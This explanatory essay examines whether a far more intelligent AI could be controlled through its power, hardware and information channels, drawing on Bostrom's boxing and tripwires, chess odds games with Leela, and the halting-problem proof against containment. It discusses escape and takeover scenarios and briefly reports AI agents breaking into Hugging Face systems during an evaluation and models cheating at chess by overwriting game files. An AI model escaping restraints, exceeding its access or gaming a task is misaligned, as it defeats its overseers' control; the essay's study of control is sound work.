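# Whether a far more intelligent system can be controlled through its inputs and outputs

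## The question and its terms

AI control is the problem of keeping an artificial intelligence system within the power of the people who run it. The debate largely concerns a hypothetical superintelligent system, one that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers think people could never control such a system, because it would find a way around any restraint they devised. Others reply that even the most intelligent program runs on a machine that needs electricity, hardware and data from outside. They argue that whoever controls those supplies would have some control over the system, even if they were less intelligent than it.

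### A machine in a sealed room

Suppose a superintelligent program runs on a computer in a locked room. A power cable and a data line enter through the wall. A screen outside the room shows the program's answers to an operator, the usual word for a person who reads the system's outputs, supplies its inputs or can switch it off.

The walls are the system's boundary: the line around it across which information, energy and matter pass in and out. A channel is any route by which something crosses that line, whether or not the builders intended it. In the simple case the traffic consists of:

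- information going in along the data line, such as questions, documents and software updates;
- information coming out on the screen;
- electricity going in through the cable;
- heat coming out, since nearly all the electricity that a computer draws ends up as heat;
- hardware going in, whenever somebody opens the door to replace a disk or add processors.

An operator could use any of these to affect the machine. He can choose which documents go down the data line, limit the screen to "yes" or "no", cut the current, or refuse to deliver more processors. He can even use heat, though crudely, by turning off the cooling, which soon forces the computer to slow down or shut off.

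Each channel gives the operator a different kind of control. Cutting the power will end a computation, but no adjustment to the power will make the machine design a vaccine. A well-phrased question might get it to design one, but doesn't guarantee that it will stop afterwards. The machine can also influence the outside world through these channels. If the operator reads the screen and then phones a laboratory, the machine has had an effect outside the room through him.

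### Steering, limiting and stopping

The word "control" covers at least three different powers over a system.

Steering means making the system bring about the outcomes its controllers want. For example, an operator asks for a cheaper battery and receives a design that works. Limiting means keeping the system's effects within a set range without choosing what it does inside that range. A fuse that blows at two kilowatts limits the machine's power, but the machine can still use that power to design batteries, play chess or plan an escape. Stopping means ending the system's operation at a time its controllers choose, for example by switching off the breaker.

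A party can hold one of these powers without the others. A jailer limits a prisoner but does not steer him, since the walls hold him whether he is writing a novel or plotting revenge. A lobbyist who persuades a government to pass a bill has steered it on that bill but cannot limit or dismiss it. A passenger who pulls the emergency brake stops the train but had no say in its route or speed.

Stopping also depends on timing, because throwing the breaker does not recall anything that has already crossed the boundary. If the operator carried a design out of the building yesterday, the design remains in the world, and if it was a copy of the program, the breaker stops only one of two running systems. Limiting the machine's effects also makes it less useful. A room with no screen and no data line would hold its informational effects close to nothing, but nobody would have a reason to build such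 a room.

Much of the recent literature on "loss of control" does not define control, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, which are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. This definition emphasizes what people get rather than what a machine does. In the paper's example, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry after a splendid harvest. By the same reasoning, people might keep an AI system confined and still lose control of something they care about, such as the food supply. Most of the definitions the paper reviews concern people's failure to constrain or oversee an AI system, which is closer to limiting the system than to control in this sense. The paper also treats control as a matter of degree that depends on who holds it and at what level, so a company may control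 a system that the public does not.

### Control and alignment

A system is aligned if its goals fit those of the people it serves. Control, by contrast, concerns what people can make the system do or stop it from doing.

Control and alignment can each exist without the other. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot steer, limit or stop the surgeon, but usually does well because the surgeon wants him to. The prisoner in the earlier example may hate his jailer and still remain in the cell. If the limits on a system held perfectly, its goals would not affect whether it could do catastrophic harm. They would still greatly affect whether anyone got useful work out of it, because a hostile system could give bad answers even if it were perfectly confined.

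Writers use "control" in different senses. The computer scientist Stuart Russell subtitled his book *Human Compatible* (2019) *AI and the Problem of Control*, and Chin and colleagues read the problem he means as largely one of alignment. Their own framework has four requirements for being in control: the ability to set goals, sufficient alignment of goals, enough variety of response to deal with disturbances, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. That is a sensible way to study organisations. For a far more intelligent system, though, including alignment in the definition of control obscures the point in dispute, which is how much people could do if alignment failed.

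### What "far more intelligent" can mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of this debate's vocabulary, distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom compared a neuron's peak firing rate, about 200 times a second, with a microprocessor's roughly two billion cycles a second, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. This gap does not measure the difference in thinking speed because, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out, clock speed alone does not determine a processor's performance, and the brain does far more in parallel. Even a much smaller advantage would change the operator's position. If the machine thought a thousand times faster than the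 operator, it would have the equivalent of nearly seventeen hours to think during each minute he spent reading the screen.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that this form works best on tasks that can be split into parallel pieces, and that communication between its parts adds overhead. A collective system is also harder to picture as sealed in a room, because it could run in a hundred buildings on several continents. Its boundary would then enclose all of those buildings and the lines between them.

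A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. The guide compares this difference in kind to the one between humans and other animals. Dogs could not do algebra even if they had more time or there were more of them.

Limiting hardware and electricity affects these forms differently. Extra processors and electricity increase speed and the number of minds fairly directly, so withholding them should reduce both. Quality of thought depends less directly on them. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose restricting the memory, clock speed and electricity of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad range of human thought, so that it does not exceed human ability. They concede that a machine restricted this way could match a human in speed and still be superintelligent in quality. Their proposal therefore also needs software limits to stop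 the system from upgrading its own hardware or buying computing power online. Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually produce the others, since a fast enough mind could spend its time designing a better one. If so, whether a limit on one form lasts depends partly on whether it also stops that form from producing the others.

No AI system fitted any of these descriptions in October 2026, but people had begun to lose control of weaker ones. In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by taking actions on computers. During the evaluation, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and several gained access to the internet. Kevin Roose discussed the episode in the New York Times in *Why the Hugging Face Hack Should Make You Worry More About A.I.*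 (September 2026). The case fits Chin and colleagues' claim that people can lose control to AI systems far below superintelligence. Stopping AI systems had also become a matter of policy. Politico reported in September 2026 that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had signed an executive order under which the state would consider a "kill switch".

### Turing, Good and Bostrom

The idea of controlling a thinking machine through its power supply is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing considered why many people dislike the thought of an intelligent machine. He said that it might think better than they do, and that even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled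 as a species.

Later writers can easily read too much into this remark. Turing's subject was human pride. He introduced the remark with "even if we could" and did not ask whether the method would work. The phrase "at strategic moments" also suggests interrupting a machine that people go on using, rather than shutting it down for good. In another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, he said that at some stage people should expect the machines "to take control".

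In the same broadcast, Turing responded to Ada Lovelace, who had written in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, unless it is faulty, but denied that they must understand what their orders will lead to, just as a gardener can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. Someone could therefore control all of a machine's inputs and still steer it very poorly.

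The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (see Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, which quotes the passage in full).

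In Good's wording, people depend on the machine to tell them how to control it. They would have to trust its advice before they could check it, so the machine must already be docile, which is a matter of its motives. In later terms, he made control depend on something close to alignment. He also doubted that he could foresee how later machines, designed by other machines, would work: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

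Bostrom separated these strands in 2014. He divided the answers to what he called the control problem into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide from the same reading group, summarises his methods of capability control:

- Boxing minimises the interaction between the system and the outside world. The system must interact a little to be of use, and small leaks are hard to close.
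- Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation serves its own goals, for example through rewards that it cannot seize for itself.
- Stunting holds down the system's abilities or the information it receives. A strong system may infer a great deal from very little.
- Tripwires are tests that run without the system's knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some line.

Boxing and stunting limit a system, and tripwires stop it. Incentives come closest to steering it, since they are meant to draw out particular behaviour without changing its goals. Bostrom's motivation selection methods include writing acceptable goals directly into the system, giving it only modest ambitions, and enhancing a mind that already has decent motives. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) stresses his view that methods of either kind must be in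 place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too strong to constrain.

The science writer Brian Clegg did not accept that last step. His review of the book was mostly favourable, according to *Superintelligence 13*, but he thought Bostrom had given too little attention to basic ways of cutting the machine's power, up to shutting down the power station that supplies it. The guide also warns that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only delay a superintelligence, giving other people time to build one without restraints. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a restrained system might still do enough useful work to help its makers reach a safer position.

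### The two arguments

The argument against control starts from the difference in ability. To control an agent, people must anticipate what it will try, and an agent that far outperforms them at planning, engineering and persuasion will find actions they did not anticipate. Any restraint that people design and operate will therefore fail eventually. Russell and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton support this conclusion with analogies to animals and family life.

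The argument from energy and hardware starts from the fact that a superintelligent system is physical. However intelligent it is, it needs energy and matter to think and act, and these must cross its boundary. Whoever controls what crosses the boundary can therefore limit or stop what the system does without understanding its thoughts.

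## Whether a less intelligent party can control a more intelligent one

People who think that nobody could control a superintelligent system often argue by comparison with gorillas, babies or chess players. The reasoning behind these comparisons has four steps:

1. Controlling an agent that resists is a contest.
2. The more intelligent side wins such contests.
3. The less intelligent side cannot foresee how it will lose, so it cannot prepare.
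4. Attempts to control a far more intelligent agent therefore fail.

Premises 1 and 2 would be enough to support the conclusion if the more intelligent side always won. Premise 3 answers the objection that people could prepare at leisure, because they would build the room, the cable and the screen before turning the machine on. The conclusion covers control in general, but a contest over the machine's work may end differently from a contest over the circuit breaker.

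### Gorillas, babies and a slow executive

Russell calls his version the gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible*, he observes that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now survive only as far as humans allow. He asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

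The comparison with gorillas shows how badly a species can fare beside a more intelligent one. It is weaker evidence about control, because gorillas never controlled humans. They did not create the first humans, manage their food supply or confine them. Humans mostly did not set out to defeat gorillas, but destroyed their habitat by clearing forest for farmland and timber. A more capable party can evidently ruin a weaker one without any contest between them, which is a reason for worry even if premise 1 fails.

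At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one (Rogelberg, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, 2025). He proposed that companies build something like a maternal instinct into their systems, and he expected most such systems to want to keep it.

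A baby can get its mother to feed it by crying, but it cannot keep her in the room. Crying works only because she already wants the baby to live, so Hinton's example is one of alignment. He recommends it because he expects attempts to dominate AI to fail. He also calls it the only example of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. If he is right, no less intelligent party has ever controlled a more intelligent one that did not care for it.

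The physicist Anthony Aguirre made a longer case in his essay *Control Inversion* (2025), in which he argues that superintelligent agents would take power away from whoever built them. He says that people have meaningful control of a system if they can understand it, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons for thinking that they would not have this over a superintelligence:

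- Control is adversarial, and the adversary would be faster and a better strategist.
- Even a perfectly aligned system would think so much faster and more deeply than people that their control would be impossible or empty, as with a chief executive who lives at a fiftieth of his company's speed.
- Companies that race one another, and profit from handing decisions to machines, tend to undermine the safeguards they would need.

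The argument about speed does not depend on premise 1, since it applies to a willing system too. But Aguirre's test is demanding because it requires all five powers at once. Four of them are ways to steer a system (by changing its goals or overriding its decisions), limit its behaviour, or stop it in an emergency. The fifth is understanding, so a system too complicated for anyone to follow would fail his test even if a guard could still switch it off. He also leaves one route open in theory, in which designers prove mathematically that their systems meet a specification and expand the systems' capability gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice.

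### Uncontrollable by definition

The boldest version comes from philosophy. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues that humans control a superintelligence in no possible world, and that nobody needs to investigate the actual world to find this out. His proof has ten steps, but its core is short. Write I(x) for the intelligence of x:

- A superintelligence x is by definition more intelligent than every human h, so I(x) > I(h).
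- Whoever limits a superintelligence is at least as intelligent as it is. If y limits x, then I(y) ≥ I(x).
- Suppose that some human h limits x. Then I(h) ≥ I(x), which contradicts the definition.

The argument is valid, so its success depends on the rule that only an equal can limit a superintelligence. Bostrom's definition, which Rudnick adopts, covers only how well a system performs on cognitive tasks, not what could limit it. If the rule is a claim about the world, it needs evidence. Otherwise, Rudnick must make it part of the meaning of "superintelligent". A machine that outperformed everyone at physics, strategy and persuasion would then not count as superintelligent if a guard could limit it with a circuit breaker. People would still want to know whether a guard could limit the particular machine they faced.

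Rudnick concedes that the general form of his rule has a counterexample, in which a less intelligent organism controls a more intelligent one. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* infects an ant and makes it bite down on a leaf high in a tree, then grows out of the ant's body and infects others. Researchers found the fungus in the ants' muscles but not in their brains, so it appears to move the ant directly without changing what the ant wants. Because of this counterexample, Rudnick restricts his rule to superintelligences and suggests there may be a threshold of intelligence above which only an equal can impose limits. He admits he does not know why such a threshold should exist.

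Rudnick also compares the problem to chess. Nobody can beat AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, in a fair game. He allows that a person might beat it using "cheats", such as taking days over each move while the program has minutes, or consulting a stronger computer. Outside chess, he argues, the only rules are the laws of physics, which neither side can break, so the outcome depends on the two sides' intelligence.

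That last step does not follow, because taking days over a move breaks tournament rules but no law of physics. If the laws of physics are the only rules, all of Rudnick's cheats are allowed, as are locked doors, armed guards and control of the power station.

Rudnick considers two further objections, that people might give a system a lasting goal while it is still weak and that a superintelligence might consent to a limit. He replies that the system could later drop the goal or withdraw its consent. He then narrows his claim to "significant" control, which must come from human intervention and last as long as the system does. He says nobody can guarantee that a goal will last, since even a cosmic ray might alter it. By that standard, a jailer does not control a prisoner, because an earthquake might bring down the prison wall. Rudnick gives good reasons to doubt that people could ever be certain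 of controlling a superintelligence, but this is a much weaker conclusion than the one in his title.

### Whether the system would resist

Premise 1 is close to a truism, since controlling an agent that resists is a contest. It leaves open whether a superintelligent system would resist. The computer scientist Yann LeCun sees no general reason to expect that it would. In Scientific American in 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans have that drive because they descend from social animals whose rank helped them survive and breed. Machines have no such ancestry, so intelligence alone would not make them want to rule anyone.

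Hinton thinks a system could seek control without any desire to rule. He expects an intelligent system that acts on its own to develop two subgoals very quickly, staying alive and getting more control, because both would help it achieve almost any other goal. If so, people would face a system that resisted them even if LeCun is right about the origin of human ambition.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to suggest that a system whose goals differ from people's may still cooperate with them or avoid them, as powerful agents often do with one another. These arrangements usually last because each side can hurt the other, though. A wolf avoids a bear because the bear can injure it, but it has no such reason to avoid a hare. The argument is therefore strongest if people already have some power over the system.

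Nobody can settle in advance whether a given system would resist, but this may not matter much to people who design restraints. They need to know whether the restraints would hold if it did. Similarly, a bank buying a vault needs to know whether it would keep out a thief, even if the bank trusts its customers.

### Weaker parties that hold stronger ones

Premise 2 does not always hold, because in many familiar cases the more intelligent or better-informed party does not get its way. The cases differ in which power the other party holds.

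A parasitic fungus can steer an ant, but only just before the ant dies and only for one purpose. This ability evolved through natural selection as countless variants of the fungus infected countless ants, and most of those variants presumably failed. People could not learn to control a superintelligent system by similar trial and error if a single failure could be catastrophic. A superintelligence could also study the people trying to control it and change its tactics, which an ant cannot do with its parasite.

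Most shareholders know far less about a company than its managers do. They rarely steer it from day to day, but they can stop its managers by electing directors who will dismiss the chief executive. They also limit managers through audits and votes on mergers. Even so, managers can present the accounts in a flattering light, or overpay themselves for years, before anyone acts. A dismissal also takes effect only because banks, courts and staff stop recognizing the dismissed person's authority.

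A health minister who cannot follow an epidemiologist's model can still choose between the policies the epidemiologist proposes, withhold money, or appoint someone else. The minister can therefore steer, limit and stop the epidemiologist. This control is weakest at the list of policies, because an epidemiologist who leaves out an option or describes it badly steers the minister. Ministers usually deal with this by asking a rival expert.

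A jailer limits what a prisoner can do without directing what he does. He can hold even a brilliant prisoner, because the walls work without the jailer being smarter. Prisoners do sometimes escape, often through something the designers overlooked or by winning over a guard. Prisons can tolerate this because police catch many escapees and an escaped prisoner is still one person. But a program that copied itself onto computers around the world might be impossible to recapture.

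In each case the less intelligent party holds something that the more intelligent one needs or cannot get past, such as its muscles, its job, its budget or a door. These cases are enough to refute Hinton's "only". The human cases prove less about superintelligence, because the gap in ability is small and the less intelligent party has thousands of equally able people on its side, including auditors, lawyers and police. A more careful version of premise 2 is that the more intelligent side tends to win unless the other side has a large enough advantage of another kind. The cases above don't show how large that advantage must be.

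### Predicting the result without the moves

A beginner playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can predict that he will lose even though he cannot predict its moves. If he could, he would play as well as it does. People who doubt that a superintelligence can be controlled rely on the same kind of prediction. They can reasonably think escape is likely without being able to describe how it would happen.

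Operators can use this kind of prediction too. If Stockfish has only its king left, the beginner knows, without working out its moves, that it cannot checkmate him, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. Similarly, an engineer can predict that a computer without electricity will stop, whatever it was computing.

A beginner at chess expects to lose an even game to an opponent who is far better at finding good moves. But if that opponent has only a king, no sequence of moves will let him checkmate the beginner. Similarly, if a restraint rules out a whole class of results, its designers don't have to foresee the plans that would lead to those results.

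The engineers do have to be right about the class. The rules settle this in chess, but with a real machine the engineers must establish that the cable is the only source of power and the screen the only way out. If they have missed a channel, they are in the same position as the beginner in an even game. Premise 3 is right that the weaker side cannot foresee the stronger side's plans, but it rests on the false assumption that every kind of preparation depends on foreseeing them.

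### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players even out unequal games by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which they call giving odds. This makes chess a convenient place to measure how much material makes up for how much skill. Players measure skill by Elo rating. The expected score of a player rated A against a player rated B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

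Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below his opponent can expect to score one point in every eleven games. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, put his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish 14's at 3549. The formula predicts that he would score about one point in 1.3 million games without a handicap.

He then played Stockfish with some of its pieces missing. With an extra queen he won nine games out of ten. With two extra bishops he won two of the first four, and he estimated his chances at about half. With an extra rook he lost around twenty games before he drew one and played about thirty more before he won, a success rate of about 2%. With an extra knight he lost every game. These are small samples from one player, but the jump from one in a million to nine in ten is too large to be chance.

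His method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. On the usual count, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. Without its queen, Stockfish starts with 30 points to the human's 39, a 30% advantage for the human. If the players exchange all their knights and bishops, Stockfish has 18 points to the human's 27, and the advantage grows to 50%. The position also becomes simpler, so the computer has fewer chances to set traps.

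The rook helped him much less, although it is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops. It starts in a corner and is usually most useful late in the game. Until then he was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, and by the time he could use the rook he had usually lost most of his lead. A government that could cut off a data centre's electricity only after a month in court might be in a similar position.

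An advantage is also worth more to someone who knows how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near international master level (the title below grandmaster), and closer to 600 when the weaker player is rated around 1800. Between average eight-year-olds it hardly matters, because both will lose pieces by accident.

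### Engines trained to play at a disadvantage

Stockfish is poorly suited to this test because its developers built it to find the best move against the best defence. A side without its queen loses to perfect play whatever it does, so Stockfish scores a move that is hard to answer only slightly higher than one that is easy to answer.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain how a player can take risks to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability cannot be exploited, but he does not exploit anyone either. Against an opponent who always plays rock, he would do better to play paper every time, at the risk that the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, takes a similar risk when it starts with missing pieces. It avoids exchanges and steers toward strange pawn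 structures that few people have studied. A stronger opponent would punish some of these moves, but humans often do not.

Leela's developers got this behaviour partly by further training an existing neural network on games in which Leela started without a knight and faced an engine that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*).

They also changed how the engine searches. Leela builds a tree of possible continuations and returns most often to the moves that have worked out best so far for whichever side is to play. The longer it searches, the closer the opponent's moves in the tree come to perfect play. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured this effect in an engine playing without its queen. Against a fixed opponent, the engine won 35% of its games when it examined 800 positions per move and 25% when it examined 20,000, because the longer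 search planned for a stronger opponent than the one it faced.

Joshi's remedy applies only to the opponent's turns. After a set number of visits to a position, the search freezes each reply's share of those visits and from then on chooses the opponent's replies at random in those proportions. If the limit is ten visits and six went to a tempting capture, the imagined opponent will make that capture 60% of the time, even if deeper search shows that it loses a piece. The search keeps refining the engine's own moves as usual. With this change, the engine won 58% of its games at 800 positions per move and 82% at 20,000.

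The table compares matches played before and after the specialised training. The Lenderman result comes from Marcogio9, and the others come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Kaufman's post *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Times are minutes per player plus seconds added for each move.

| Date | Human side | Leela starts without | Time | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
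|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, before the training | David Navara, grandmaster | a knight | several fast controls | 2, 2, 6 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster (unofficial) | a knight | 15 + 10 | 14, 2, 2 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | a knight | several fast controls | 6, 7, 1 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | a rook | 3 + 2 | 7, 5, 2 |
| November 2025 | 17 players, average rating 2166 | a rook | 90 + 30 | 18, 8, 5 |

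Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, so their matches come close to a controlled comparison. Within nine months, a handicap that had given a grandmaster a comfortable win was no longer enough. Nakamura, one of the best fast-chess players in the world, had already lost 14 to 2 to Leela even though it started without a knight. Kaufman writes that he expected the larger handicap of a rook to make more of a difference than it did.

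In early 2026 Kaufman, who chooses the settings for Leela's odds games, offered a small prize to the first strong player to finish ahead of Leela when it started without its queen and the player started without a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day.

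More time helps the human a great deal. With a rook missing, Leela performed at a rating of about 2900 in fast games against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, and at about 2300 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Even there, every human who won played with at least 97% accuracy by Stockfish's measure. Kaufman later estimated that, in slow games, an extra rook would make an even match for an international master rated about 2400, and an extra knight for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes a score that roughly fits the second estimate. Benjamin, rated 2473 and playing with an extra knight, led 4 to 3 with one slow game left.

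Ordinary players can play Leela with a wider range of handicaps. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts games from the website Lichess by the pieces missing, from two knights up to a queen and two rooks, and by the human's rating and thinking time. The results probably make Leela look stronger than it is, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting, and many copy the engine's fast pace. Large handicaps still help the human. One commenter, who had played about fifteen ordinary games in his life, beat Leela within nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

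Chess therefore supports the careful version of premise 2. A large enough material advantage beats any amount of skill, but how large it must be depends on whether the more skilled player understands its opponent. An extra queen was enough for titotal to beat a program that took no account of its opponent. A superintelligent system would probably study its operators, so a safety margin that held against a system less adapted to them might be much too small.

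### Draws, walls and fixed rules

Most of these contests tested whether the human could win, but a draw would be enough for an operator who only wants to keep a system inside its boundary. Draws are much easier to get. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found that Leela, when far behind, would usually repeat moves with them until the game was drawn, although this did not help them win the prize.

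In the discussion under Kaufman's post, an amateur named Pablo Restrepo published three fast games against Leela, which was playing without a rook. He was rated about 2080 on Lichess, far below Nakamura, and he drew all three. He blocked the position with pawns and waited. The longest game lasted 125 moves, and he spent most of them moving his king between two squares. The games are only an illustration, because Restrepo chose which ones to publish and Leela's settings make it accept early draws when it is losing, but they show a weaker player drawing with a stronger one without trying to outplay it.

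Chess players call a defensive position that the other side cannot break through a fortress. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra rooks but no way to use them. A human can see at once that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until it can foresee the draw under the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without progress. Stockfish beats every human despite this blind spot, so the post reasonably concludes that an AI system could defeat people without being better than them at everything. The example also suggests that a weaker player can hold off a stronger one after building a fortress, though most games against Stockfish end long before anyone can build one.

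Chess probably overstates the weaker side's chances in other ways. Both players see the whole board, and neither can win over the other's pieces or bring in new ones from outside. A player who starts without a queen can get one only by promoting a pawn. An AI system at a disadvantage might be able to change the rules. Rogelberg mentions a study in which AI models cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files or by using another engine to choose their moves. titotal himself lists secrecy, new technology, defections and betrayal among the things that would help a more intelligent party outside chess. One of his readers added that a hostile superintelligence would not reveal that there was a contest until it was sure of winning.

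But people might start with a much larger advantage than an extra queen. titotal imagines a rogue system caught early, with the world's armed forces against it and its servers still dependent on people for electricity. The system might also lack practice. Leela's odds bots had played over a million games by December 2025, while a system trying to get out of a monitored computer might have only one attempt. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes researchers who consider this a handicap for a confined system, since one that fails and gets caught will probably be worse off and may be unable to learn from the failure. Its operators would have had little practice too. They could rehearse against weaker systems or against people playing the system's part, but this might not prepare them for the real one, just as grandmasters learned very little from Navara's win over Leela about the engine that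 Liang faced nine months later.

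## The proof that containment cannot be computed

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argued that containing a superintelligent system is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can compute. The 2021 journal version kept the proof but narrowed the claim to "total containment". The core of the proof is correct, but it shows that no procedure can predict, for every possible program, whether it will do harm, which is a weaker result than the title suggests.

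### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program is a finite list of instructions. A program that counts down from ten and stops is said to halt, while one that keeps adding one to a number runs forever. A programmer can often tell which will happen by reading the code, but for some short programs nobody knows. One such program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is unsolved, is false. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) reports that mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10^18, but there might be a larger one.

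The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly answers, in finite time, whether the program halts on that input. Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Suppose that it did, and call it Halts. A programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and works as follows:

- If Halts predicts that P will halt when given its own text, Contrary runs forever.
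- If Halts predicts that P will run forever, Contrary halts.

Contrary can be given its own text as input. If Halts predicts that Contrary will halt, Contrary runs forever, and if Halts predicts that Contrary will run forever, Contrary halts. The prediction is wrong either way, so Halts cannot exist.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost any question about what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of whether an AI agent will stay within its refund limit. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita,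 2026) points out that a procedure can easily check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues write R for a program and D for its input, which for a superintelligent system would be the state of the world. Their proof has five steps:

1. Suppose that a function Harm(R, D) always finishes, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. It must work this out without harming anyone.
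2. A function Control(R, D) acts on the answer. It disables the program if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE.
3. Take any program T and any input I. Write a program HaltHarm(T, I) that first runs T on I, in isolation from the world, and then executes HarmHumans(), a command that harms people and takes a finite time.
4. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful command. If T runs forever, it never gets there. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts.
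5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. TRUE would mean that T halts, and FALSE that it runs forever. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist. Control cannot exist either, because anyone could read off Harm's answer from whether Control let the program run.

This argument covers arbitrary programs, whereas a superintelligent system would be one particular program. To extend the argument to such a system, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any program on any input, and that its language includes the command HarmHumans(). Someone could then give HaltHarm to the system as part of its input. A procedure that predicted what the system would do on every possible input would again solve the halting problem.

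The assumption also applies to people. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person who strictly follows rules, using only writing materials and an eraser, can do the work of a universal machine, one that can run any program. By the same reasoning, no procedure can predict whether a person who follows whatever instructions he receives will ever do harm. Jailers still hold such people without predicting what they would do if freed.

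### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that classifies every program correctly, but proofs about particular programs are still possible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, makes this point. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

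The theorem also allows a checker that never passes an unsafe program, provided that it sometimes rejects safe ones. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods are possible, but say that at best people would have to accept a small positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. However, rejecting a safe program is much less dangerous than passing an unsafe one, and a checker that refuses whenever it is unsure can limit its errors to rejecting safe programs.

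Pérez-Acle shows that if a program ever breaks a rule such as "never perform this forbidden action", anyone who runs it long enough will see this happen, but no amount of watching can show that it will keep the rule forever. Rules about secrets are harder still to check. If a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives, no general method can confirm every leak, and none can confirm every absence of a leak, because a program that hasn't finished its report may only be slow.

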